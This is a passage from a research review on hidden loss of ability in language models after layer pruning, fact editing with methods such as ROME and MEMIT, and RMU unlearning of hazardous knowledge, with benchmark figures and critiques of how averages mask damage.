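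Function calling and mathematics collapsed in every model. Removing only four of Qwen's 28 blocks left them at 0.00 and 0.01 respectively. After losing a single block, Llama kept at least 0.75 of every ability except mathematics, which fell to 0.35. The order in which the other abilities declined depended on the model. After correction for guessing, the four models' rankings of ability loss had an agreement score of 0.62 out of 1, down from 0.92 on uncorrected figures.

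The choice of sample text doesn't explain this collapse, although it largely explained the one for Lithuanian. Dhoka and colleagues computed Block Influence on 126 examples, of which a sixth were mathematics problems and a sixth were function calls. Part of the collapse is a formatting failure. After pruning, Llama wrote a readable function call for only 6% of prompts and Qwen for none, and a model that picks the right tool but gets the brackets wrong scores zero.

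There is some evidence that removing layers damages mathematical calculation itself. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one block at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They asked 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer, so the model didn't need to write out any steps. Removing a block near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered accuracy. They conclude that pruning harms arithmetic, not just long answers. However, the right token could still have ranked second, as it might if the model could recognize the answer but not produce it, so the test doesn't show that the ability was completely gone.

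In the same experiments, removing one block from Qwen2.5-7B sharply increased the number of unmatched brackets in its code, but its news summaries mostly stayed as good as before. Removing block 24 from Mistral-7B made the model ramble after giving a valid answer, without a corresponding drop in its task scores.

Apart from the rambling, these are poor examples of hidden loss. SmolLM2 kept 87% of its MMLU score before correction, and an engineer who checked nothing else might have accepted the pruned model. But its accuracy on 200 ordinary school mathematics problems had fallen from 39% to about 2%, a drop large enough to notice without rare test cases or a large sample. Function calling is also an obvious thing to test in a model meant to operate software. The simplest way to catch such losses is to run a second benchmark alongside MMLU.

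### What recovery training brings back

Dhoka and colleagues then trained the pruned models on examples of five abilities (all but knowledge) and on general instructions. The unpruned model of the same family generated the answers, and the researchers discarded any that failed a check for the skill. They trained only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to every remaining block. The table gives retention after 1 million and 4.48 million tokens of this training, split evenly among the six kinds of example. The figures are averages over three runs and include points from guessing.

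| Model | Function calling | Mathematics | Structured output | Instructions | Safety | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.38 → 0.58 | 1.49 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.70 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.15 → 1.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.21 → 0.29 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.93 → 0.77 | 0.15 → 0.34 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 1.04 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.94 |
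| OLMo-2-1B | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.21 → 0.37 | 0.77 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.81 → 0.80 |

Function calling went from almost nothing to between 54% and 97% of its original level within a million tokens of further training. This fast recovery suggests that pruning had mostly disrupted the ability without erasing it. The examples may also have taught the models what the tests required, since Llama ended up much better at structured output than before pruning, and recovery alone can't explain that.

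Mathematics recovered slowly and remained the weakest ability in every model, even though the training and test problems came from the same collection. Instruction following never got above 77%. Correcting for guessing lowers Qwen's knowledge score from 0.67 to about 0.42. The figures cover only these six abilities. All the data were in English, for example, so the models could have lost other languages without anyone noticing.

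Longer training also did some harm, which the average score hid. Between 1 million and 4.48 million tokens of training, SmolLM2's function calling fell from 93% to 77% of its original level, while its average across the six abilities rose from 77% to 79% (counting anything above 100% as 100%).

The choice of weights to train also mattered. Retraining the last three blocks in full, instead of adding adapters everywhere, made little difference to Llama but lowered the average by 0.05 to 0.18 in the other three models. These drops were larger than the gain any of them got from the additional 3.48 million tokens.

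Short trials predicted recovery poorly. Dhoka and colleagues tested an automatic planner that ran 21 trials, none longer than 300,000 tokens, and fitted a recovery curve to each ability. The curves implied that mathematics would regain at most 10% of its original level in Qwen and 4% in SmolLM2, so the planner gave it few tokens. With longer, evenly split training, the two models reached 29% and 34%. For Llama, the planner forecast full recovery at 4.48 million tokens, but the actual figure was 58%. The trials couldn't distinguish an ability that was recovering slowly from one that wasn't recovering at all. When Dhoka and colleagues used the planner's trial tokens for longer, evenly split training, every model did at least as well as it had with the planner.

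Larger models also recovered only part of their mathematics. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from models with 7 and 8 billion weights, then trained them on answers written by the unpruned versions. With general instructions as training data, Llama-3.1-8B regained about 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that require writing an answer. They then retrained all the weights on GSM8K's training problems. Llama's score on its test rose from 0.9% to 51.5% (79.3% before pruning). Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2% (89.4% before pruning), and Mistral-7B reached only 11.3% (46.1% before pruning).

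More data might close the gap, but the one large-scale example isn't encouraging. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is a public model that has half the layers of its parent and was trained on about 94 billion tokens after the cut. After some further training by Shrestha and colleagues, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, or 49% of the baseline, and kept 34% of the baseline score on a programming test. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, because the cut was twice as deep as their own and the model's developers chose the layers and data differently. They don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

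### Refusing dangerous requests

The safety test consists of 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones. A model's score is the average of the percentage of dangerous requests it refuses and the percentage of harmless ones it doesn't refuse. A model that never refuses therefore scores 50%, even if its answers are nonsense. This is why safety retention looked high before correction, at 0.75 to 0.85, and fell to between 0.29 and 0.64 afterwards. The unpruned models refused 66–97% of dangerous requests, and the pruned ones refused 29–51%.

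Evenly split recovery training, which included examples of refusals, brought the score back to about its original level in all four models. It also brought back Qwen's excessive refusals. The original model had refused 51% of harmless requests, and the retrained one still refused 52% after 4.48 million tokens.

The planner selected the mixture of examples with the highest predicted total retention across the six abilities, and for Qwen this mixture contained no refusal examples. The retrained model refused 50% of dangerous requests, down from 97% in the original, and 6% of harmless ones, down from 51%. These changes nearly cancel in the average, so the safety score fell only from 73% to 72%.

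This is the experiment's closest match to the high-modernist analogy. An automatic procedure rebuilt a model to do well on explicit measures, and a protective behaviour dropped by half while the measure meant to track it barely changed. But the change is visible when the two rates are examined separately, as Dhoka and colleagues recommend always doing. Some users would also welcome the large drop in refusals of harmless requests. The researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases, a method that matched human judgement on 92% of a sample of 240 responses. They didn't check whether the answers to dangerous requests were harmful.

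### Forecasting the damage

If engineers could forecast what a cut would do to each ability, they could avoid many of these losses. Cheng and colleagues looked for a formula that would do this, for the removal of individual weights rather than whole blocks. They measured damage by loss, which is the average of −log(p) over the tokens of a reference answer, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. If the loss rises by 0.1, the typical probability of a correct token falls by about 10%. For mathematics and code, their formula is

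rise in loss = A × (s / 0.3)^γ,

where s is the sparsity. A is the rise at 30% sparsity, which they calculate from the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and its loss before pruning. They fitted γ as 3.75 for mathematics and 3.05 for code, so doubling the sparsity multiplies the predicted damage to mathematics by about 13.

With an exponent that large, an engineer who removes a few weights and finds no harm learns little about what a larger cut will do. At 10% sparsity, the predicted damage to mathematics is less than 2% of the damage at 30%, and measurement noise can easily hide it. Cheng and colleagues tried to set A for each new model from one measurement at the mildest cut, but this didn't improve the forecasts.

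They fitted the formula on some models and tested it on others. The table shows the average error, in the same units as the loss, and the error from predicting no damage.

| Test | Mathematics | Code | Predicting no damage (mathematics, code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Pythia models, magnitude pruning | 0.073 | 0.104 | – |
| New OLMo-2 models, formula refitted to OLMo-2 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.080, 0.091 |
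| New Pythia models, formula refitted to Wanda | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.043, 0.058 |
| New OLMo-2 models, formula fitted to Pythia | 0.724 | 1.883 | 0.080, 0.091 |

The formula works well for models similar to those already measured. If it isn't refitted for another model family, its predictions there are 9 to 20 times worse than assuming that pruning has no effect. It also fails for question answering, where the damage doesn't grow steadily with sparsity. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, about five times larger than any used for fitting, the median damage in the smaller models was a better predictor than a regression that used the model's own details.

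Model size doesn't reliably predict the damage across families either. At 30% sparsity, the loss on mathematics rose by 0.01 in OLMo-3-32B, 4.04 in Gemma-3-27B, and 0.68 in the smaller Gemma-3-12B. Cheng and colleagues don't know what in the training of these models causes the difference.

Cheng and colleagues also have preliminary evidence, from three models, that damage builds up before the loss rises. They identified the weights that mattered most to one ability and tracked how many still stood out as pruning went deeper. The share fell smoothly from the lightest cuts onward, while the loss stayed flat until the share crossed a threshold and then rose steeply. If this holds more widely, it resembles Scott's spruce plantations, where timber yields stayed high while the soil deteriorated. Unlike the foresters, Cheng and colleagues had a measurement that revealed the decline before the loss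 rose.

Users care more about right answers than about loss. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), by Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty, gives a formula for a pruned model's accuracy: the original accuracy multiplied by a power of the share of weights kept. They found that question answering declined sharply with pruning while reasoning stayed relatively stable, roughly the reverse of what Gromov and colleagues found. The categories may be too broad to compare, since "reasoning" can mean choosing the most sensible ending to a story or solving a mathematics problem.

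Cheng and colleagues tested that accuracy formula on four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, and its average error was 14.5 percentage points. Predicting the loss first and converting it to accuracy gave an error of 26.4 points. Some of the worst errors overstated the damage. Qwen3-4B still solved 84% of the mathematics problems at 20% sparsity, where the two methods had predicted 24% and 33%. Converting the measured loss instead of the predicted loss still gave an average error of 14.7 points. Some of this error is noise, because they used few questions.

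Loss can also improve when accuracy does not. With 20% of its weights removed, Pythia-410M had a slightly lower loss on 384 questions (5.14 instead of 5.23), but it answered fewer of them exactly right (11.7% instead of 18.2%). In four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B, the loss on question answering improved but the number of right answers did not.

The gap between loss and correct answers was widest in a small Gemma model that Cheng and colleagues had trained on a larger model's answers, as a possible replacement for Gemma-3-1B. This model had a much lower loss than Gemma-3-1B (5.46 versus 6.62), but when limited to 32 tokens it got none of the 384 questions exactly right, compared with 21% for Gemma-3-1B. With 96 tokens and more lenient marking, it got 11.5% right, compared with 19.5%. The small model's training answers had no end marker, so it nearly always kept writing until it hit the limit.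 Adding the marker raised its score, but the same fix didn't remove the gap in the Pythia models.

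## Editing single facts and the damage to general ability

Model editing changes far less of a network than removing a quarter of its layers does, but it can also cause severe loss of ability. An edit changes under 1% of the weights, deletes nothing, and is meant to change a single answer. In 2024, several teams tested edited models on unrelated tasks, and some of the models had lost almost all their abilities. A programming error caused part of this damage, and the accumulation of many edits caused much of the rest.

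### How ROME rewrites a fact

Most of these experiments included Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added random noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer (Seattle) less likely. Keeping the noise, they restored one recorded activation at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Averaged over 1,000 facts, restoring a feed-forward output had a large effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where it raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for an attention output.

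A feed-forward component multiplies its input by one matrix (a table of weights), applies a simple nonlinear step, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. ROME treats W as a store of facts. The list of numbers that reaches W is the key, k, and stands for the subject. The product Wk is the value, v, and carries what the model has stored about that subject. An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k*. The engineer runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and averages the keys at the name's last token.
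2. Find a new value, v*. An optimiser searches for the output that would make the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a".
3. Change W so that it turns k* into v*, by adding

ΔW = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The first bracket is the correction, the difference between the output the engineer wants and the output W gives now. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys that Meng and colleagues collected from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying ΔW by k* leaves only the correction, so the edited matrix returns exactly v* for the subject. Of the many changes to W that would do this, ΔW changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, in total squared error.

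### Which knowledge the formula protects

The same formula gives the side effects. For any other key k, the edit shifts the output by a fraction of the correction:

a = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The edit does not affect an unrelated subject if a is 0, but applies the whole correction meant for the edited subject to it if a is 1.

Suppose each key has only two numbers. In the sample, the first is often large and the second rarely is, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The engineer edits a subject with the key (1, 1). A subject with the common key (1, 0) then gets 0.01/1.01 of the correction, or about 1%, and a subject with the rare key (0, 1) gets 99%. If the formula left out C, each would get 50%. Including C therefore protects common keys by moving nearly all of the disturbance onto rare ones.

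Directions that are rare in the Wikipedia sample therefore seem to be weakly protected, for much the same reason that pruning with English calibration data made models worse at Lithuanian. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, and the key for an obscure subject may overlap heavily with common ones, which would protect it. An experimenter could test the inference by editing many facts separately and comparing the damage to subjects with common and rare keys.

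### What editing benchmarks check

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 made-up facts that applies the three usual tests of an edit. GPT-2 XL edited with ROME scored 100% on the edited prompts and 96.4% on reworded ones. It scored 75.4% on neighbouring facts, down from 78.1% before editing.

An older benchmark, zsRE, tests for side effects with one unrelated question per edit. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these correctly both before and after editing. Meng and colleagues warn that this score isn't sensitive to damage, because zsRE draws its questions from a huge range of facts and an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects.

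CounterFact's checks compare the probabilities of two given answers, so a model can pass even if it would write some third answer. The multiple-choice tests that pruned models passed have the same weakness. Both editing benchmarks also normally test each edit on a fresh copy of the model, so they miss any damage that accumulates over successive edits.

Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with a form of fine-tuning. They found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent, although an automatic fluency score was almost the same for both methods (621.9 and 621.4).

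### Single edits that wreck a model

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that one ROME edit can ruin a model. They applied thousands of CounterFact edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, and counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on ordinary sentences rose above 1,000. Single edits collapsed GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J (6 billion weights) in 85 and Llama-2-7B in 21. In the worst case for GPT-J, perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, close to guessing.

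The standard checks could miss this. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of the product Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edited model had a perfect score for leaving other answers unchanged, but its perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275 and its PIQA accuracy dropped from 70.8% to 54.6%. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, scored zero on the same measure, yet perplexity and PIQA accuracy barely changed. The collapses were also too rare to affect an average, since even 85 edits are only 0.4% of CounterFact.

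Running every benchmark after every edit would take too long, so Yang and colleagues propose using perplexity as a warning sign of damage. They scanned the edited models with as few as 50 sentences. Across models ranging from intact to severely damaged, they found a strong correlation between perplexity and task scores. Because the range was so wide, the correlation is good evidence that perplexity detects collapse, but not that it detects modest losses. In pruned models, factual recall had already dropped when perplexity had barely changed.

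The cause was an error in ROME's published code. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out that the formula needs the same key throughout, but the code used the average key from the random texts in some places and the key for the subject with nothing in front of it in others. For most subjects the two are similar enough. But if the subject is the first token of the prompt, no text precedes it, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J the activations at that position are very different from those at other positions. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator of the formula averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse, a difference that by itself makes the update about 240 times larger.

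This explains why the subjects whose edits caused collapse in those two models were nearly all single common words, such as Canada or Minecraft, at the start of a prompt. Llama-2 adds a marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. Its 21 collapses involved names that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and the follow-up doesn't explain why these names cause collapse.

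Using the average key throughout prevented the collapses. On the edits that had made GPT-2 XL collapse, the highest perplexity was 70.7, compared with 26,085 under the old code and 68.8 in the unedited model. But the corrected edits worked in only 5.2% of these cases, because the test prompts still began with the subject. A user who typed the subject first would mostly still get the old answer. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the prompts, success rose to 100%, although it was only 16.9% on reworded prompts.

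An editing method called KN, which alters individual neurons that seem linked to a fact, did even more harm. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested four methods on three models and eight tasks, including reasoning, summarising and recognising names. A single KN edit cut LLaMA-1-7B's scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks. Gu and colleagues conclude that language models can't withstand even small changes to their weights, but KN is a poor basis for such a general conclusion because it hardly works as an editor. When Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% with no edit.

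Single-edit collapse gives the high-modernist analogy little support. The editing benchmark did not detect an enormous loss of ability, but anyone who had read a few sentences of the model's output would have noticed it, and correcting the code prevented it. The edit is also trivial to undo, because ROME adds a known table of numbers to one matrix, and an engineer who has kept that table can subtract it.

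### How many edits a model tolerates

Keeping a model up to date by editing it means making many edits to the same copy. The 2024 tests of repeated editing used models with at most 12 billion weights, most of them long outdated, so the results don't show how many edits a current model could take without damage.

The widest comparison is *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), who edited Llama-2-7B repeatedly with CounterFact facts and tested it on knowledge, mathematics and common sense. Ten ROME edits made almost no difference, but MMLU accuracy fell from 45.9% before editing to 44.2% after 20 edits, 27.0% after 50 and 0.1% after 100. The last score is so far below the 25% expected from guessing that the model must have stopped giving valid answers. After 10,000 edits by ROME or either of two related methods, models responded to every prompt with an empty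 string or random characters.

Li and colleagues found that different abilities declined to roughly the same extent. After 50 ROME edits, for example, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 14.4% to 4.2%, and accuracy on a five-choice test of common sense fell from 59.2% to 20.3%, about the level expected from guessing. If all abilities decline together, an engineer can detect the loss with almost any general benchmark and will miss it only by relying entirely on editing scores.

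Other teams got very different results with the same model. Yang and colleagues made 107 edits in a row, using facts that hadn't caused collapse when edited individually. Ma, Wang and colleagues used zsRE facts in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024). The table also covers MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers, and MEND, which trains a second network to work out the changes.

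| Method | Yang and colleagues: part of MMLU, 36.9% before editing | Li and colleagues: full MMLU, 45.9% before editing | Ma and colleagues: four general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36.8% after 107 edits | 27.0% after 50, 0.1% after 100 | Fairly stable up to 50, clear decline beyond 100 |
| MEMIT | 28.3% after 107 | 44.3% after 100, zero after 500 | Fairly stable up to 50, near zero at 100 |
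| MEND | 25.6% after 107 | 45.7% after 1,000 | Severe decline within 10–20 |

These results disagree, so they can't all hold for the methods in general. Li and colleagues note that editing depends heavily on each method's settings, which may explain some of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues also excluded facts known to cause collapse when edited, but this probably made little difference for Llama-2, because a random set of 100 facts would include one of these less than 10% of the time.

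Another possibility is that some edits had no effect. Li and colleagues measured general ability without checking whether the models had learned the new facts, so a method that changed almost nothing would look safe. This may be why MEND seems harmless in their table. The problem clearly occurred in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-2 XL survived 107 difficult edits with MEMIT at a perplexity of 73, but only 23 of the edits had worked. Measures of preserved ability therefore mean little without the success rate of the edits.

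The perplexity alarm would have missed a sharp drop on factual questions in the MEMIT test of Llama-2-7B. After the 107 ordinary edits, perplexity had risen from 37 to 100, far below the threshold of 1,000, and Yang and colleagues say that the model's capabilities were preserved. The PIQA result partly supports them, since the model kept 73% of its margin above guessing. But its score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%. Pruned models also lost stored facts before other abilities, but this pattern conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding of an even decline. The MEMIT result comes from a single series of edits, however, and an engineer who compared the two perplexities directly, instead of waiting for 1,000, would have had a warning.

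Researchers also disagree about how model size affects the damage. Li and colleagues tested Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and concluded that editing damages larger models less. Their figures don't fit this well. After ten ROME edits, the model with 1 billion weights still scored 25.5% on MMLU, whereas those with 6.9 and 12 billion scored 1.9% and 2.6%. None of the models scored much above guessing before editing, so the test could detect a breakdown but not a loss of knowledge. Ma and colleagues conclude the opposite, because 300 MEMIT edits left GPT-2 XL's scores nearly unchanged but reduced those of two larger Llama models almost to zero. If most edits to GPT-2 XL failed there too, that comparison doesn't show how size affects the damage either.

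Li and colleagues also have little evidence for their warning that a few dozen edits compromise safety. On TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 30.2% before editing, 29.1% after 20 ROME edits and 25.0% after 50. The drop at 20 edits is smaller than the standard error of about 1.6 points. In their other test, the model judges whether a statement is hateful, and the base model scored 42.8% before any editing, which is worse than guessing. Neither test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

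### Why the damage accumulates

Gu and colleagues measured how much repeated edits change a model's weights. The edited matrix is a small part of the model, but the changes within it are substantial. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, about 20% of the weights in that matrix had changed by more than 7.7%. After 15 edits, 73% had.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. A matrix stretches keys more in some directions than in others. Its largest and smallest stretches are its largest and smallest singular values, and the ratio between them is its condition number, κ. Ma and colleagues ask how far the key for an old fact would have to move, after an edit, for the matrix to return the same value as before. They derive an upper limit on this movement that includes the term

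κ × (size of the edit) / (size of W),

where the size of W is its largest singular value. In Llama-2-7B, the condition number rose rapidly with all three editing methods. Ma and colleagues conclude that each new edit disturbs the stored facts more than the one before.

The rising condition number may be more a symptom of accumulated change than its cause. They also found that it rose because the largest singular value grew, while the smallest hardly changed. Suppose that W starts with singular values between 1 and 10, and that editing raises the largest to 100. The condition number goes from 10 to 100. But for an edit of size 0.1, the term is 10 × 0.1/10 = 0.1 before and 100 × 0.1/100 = 0.1 after, because the largest singular value cancels out. It also cancels in the second of the limit's three terms. The actual disturbance may also be smaller than the upper limit.

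The accumulated change itself gives a simpler explanation. After N edits, the output for an old key k has shifted by the sum of all the updates multiplied by k. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel. If they point in similar directions, they add up, and in the extreme case of N identical edits the sum is N times as large. Ma and colleagues report the largest singular value of this sum for Llama-2-7B:

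| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 75.5 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 127.9 |
| 200 | 57.6 | 935 | 191.0 |

For ROME and MEMIT, the second hundred edits did much more damage than the first. ROME's formula offers a possible reason. The correction v* − Wk* depends on W's current output for k*, so if earlier edits have already moved that output far from its original value, the next correction has to be larger. This is also an inference, but it would produce damage that grows slowly at first and rapidly later, as Li and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both observed.

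The formula also does not specifically protect earlier edits. C contains the keys from the Wikipedia sample, not those of newly inserted facts, so a later edit can overwrite an earlier one. After Ma and colleagues made 200 ROME edits, the matrix returned values for the first 100 facts that were very different from those the edits had stored.

### Methods that limit the damage

The simplest protection is the corrected code. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) independently found the same mix-up of keys and then made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J. With the original code, the model collapsed during editing, and by the end the new answer was more probable than the old one for only 62.4% of the edited facts. With the corrected code, the figure was 97.9% and the model did not suddenly collapse. Performance on other tasks still declined at this scale, however, and the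 updates kept growing.

Their neighbour score shows further damage. When they tested the corrected edits one at a time, the model still ranked the true answer above the new one for neighbouring subjects in 80.6% of cases. After 5,000 edits in a row, it did so in 59.5%. A model with no knowledge of the neighbours would score about 50%, so roughly two-thirds of the margin above chance had gone. The four language tasks that Gupta and colleagues used to check general ability, such as judging whether a film review is positive, don't test this kind of knowledge.

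Gu and colleagues propose a remedy, RECT, which prunes the edit instead of the model. It ranks the entries of ΔW by the relative change each would make to its weight, keeps the top 40% and sets the rest to zero. The models still gave the new answers at least 94% as often as with the full update, and did better on most general tasks, including summarising and answering questions. Sentiment analysis remained a problem, and Gu and colleagues leave open whether the method works for larger numbers of edits.

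Ma and colleagues' method, PRUNE, shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated update. Despite its name, it doesn't remove any weights. PRUNE reduces any singular value larger than σ, the original matrix's largest, to σ plus the logarithm of its ratio to σ. If σ were 10 and the logarithm had base 2, the 57.6 that ROME reached after 200 edits would become about 12.5. The idea is that the excess comes from many edits pushing in the same direction, so most of it is redundant.

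PRUNE kept Llama-2-7B close to its original performance after 100 MEMIT edits that would otherwise have reduced it almost to zero. With MEND, the protection lasted only until about 20 edits. It was also uneven when Ma and colleagues used ROME to change definitions of concepts instead of facts about particular things. After 200 such edits, the model gave the new definition 35.8% of the time with PRUNE and 10.1% without it. The protected model's accuracy on factual questions had barely changed since the 20th edit (from 23.4% to 22.2%), but its accuracy on a two-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another had dropped from 63.5% to 46.2%, which is no better than guessing.

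AlphaEdit tries to prevent interference instead of shrinking it afterwards. The engineer chooses a body of knowledge to preserve and collects its keys. The method then removes from each update every part that would act on those keys, so that ΔW multiplied by any of them is zero. The outputs for those keys stay exactly the same, even after a thousand edits, because each edit adds zero to them. The engineer can also protect earlier edits by adding their keys to the collection.

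A large enough collection of keys will use every direction at least a little, so no update could protect all of them exactly. A practical version has to treat the directions that the collection seldom uses as free to edit. In the two-number example above, the whole edit would go into the second direction. The common key (1, 0) would get none of the correction, instead of ROME's 1%, and the rare key (0, 1) would get all of it, instead of 99%. If this carries over to real models, AlphaEdit would protect the chosen knowledge almost perfectly but could still damage whatever the engineer left out. A benchmark that resembles the chosen text would show no loss however many edits the engineer made, so a fair test needs questions about subjects and languages that are rare or absent in that text.

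## Unlearning that removes more than was asked

When engineers prune a model or edit a fact in it, they want its other abilities to stay the same. Unlearning is harder to judge because it is meant to remove knowledge. Suppose developers remove a model's knowledge of how to make a virus more contagious, and the model can then no longer explain how vaccines work. The procedure may have removed too much, or the two kinds of knowledge may have been impossible to separate.

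### How RMU removes a subject

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from models. In the published version of the paper, the test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions leave out the most dangerous information, since publishing it would help attackers. They cover knowledge that leads up to it or is closely related to it, on the assumption that a model without this knowledge would be of little use for making weapons.

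The removal method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It trains the model further on two collections of text. The forget set consists of biology papers and of documents about hacking from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Let M(t) be the activations that token t produces at one chosen layer of the model during this training, and M₀(t) the activations it produces in an untouched copy. Training then reduces

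L = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the retain set.

The engineer picks the direction u at random before training and keeps it fixed. The number c sets how far the activations should move in that direction, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The forget term is smallest when every token of dangerous text produces the same large, meaningless activations, which later layers can't use. The retain term is smallest when Wikipedia text produces exactly the activations it did before. Training changes only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

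Neither term of the loss covers text outside the two sets. Wikitext contains English encyclopedia articles, so nothing in the loss directly protects conversation, computer code, other languages or the refusal of dangerous requests. Textbook virology and advice on securing a network are also unprotected, except where a Wikipedia article covers them. A virology lecture probably produces activations closer to those of a paper on pathogens than to those of a typical Wikipedia article, so the altered layers may well scramble the lecture's activations too. The loss also doesn't specify what the model should say instead of a dangerous answer, and in one of Li and colleagues' tests the unlearned models produced gibberish.

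*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the related criticism that RMU and similar methods disturb activations without regard to which features they carry, even though different kinds of knowledge overlap in those activations.

Li and colleagues collected ordinary texts on biology and cybersecurity to use as retain sets, but set them aside because RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. Texts on neighbouring subjects tended to reteach the model the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. The texts most relevant to protecting nearby knowledge therefore interfered with unlearning. Li and colleagues published the unused texts so that others could find a way to use them.

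### What happened outside the headline test

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three models and tested them on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, on MMLU, and on the conversations in MT-Bench. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they doubted the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
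|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, so Zephyr lost 84% of its margin above guessing on the biology questions but only 3% of its margin on MMLU. Three older methods did much worse on the same model. One lowered MMLU accuracy to 40.7% but left biology accuracy at 50.2%.

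On individual MMLU subjects, Zephyr's accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science but fell sharply in virology and computer security. Li and colleagues conclude that RMU "unlearns too much", because the lost material included introductory knowledge that has many harmless uses. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a 30-point drop in two of them, with no change in the rest, would lower the average by about 1 point, which is roughly what Zephyr lost.

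The average hid this damage, but it was easy to foresee and to find. Li and colleagues checked the subjects closest to the forget set and reported the result in the same paper. Later work has partly adopted this check. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP and MMLU but emphasizes the MMLU subjects close to the removed ones. It reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU.

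A low WMDP score might also mean that the model still contains the knowledge but no longer uses it to answer. Li and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to pick the right answer from the model's internal activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. But further training can restore suppressed knowledge, so neither result proves that RMU erased it.

### Looking for side effects inside the model

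A subject-by-subject check can find damage only in subjects that the benchmark includes. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to detect side effects without choosing a test in advance. They applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, using Li and colleagues' settings. Afterwards the models scored 30% on WMDP and 52% on general ability. Before unlearning, Li and colleagues had measured Zephyr at 63.7% and 44.0% on the two parts of WMDP and 58.1% on MMLU. If the 52% is Zephyr's own MMLU score, the model lost about 6 points here instead of 1, but it may be a rounded figure for all three models.

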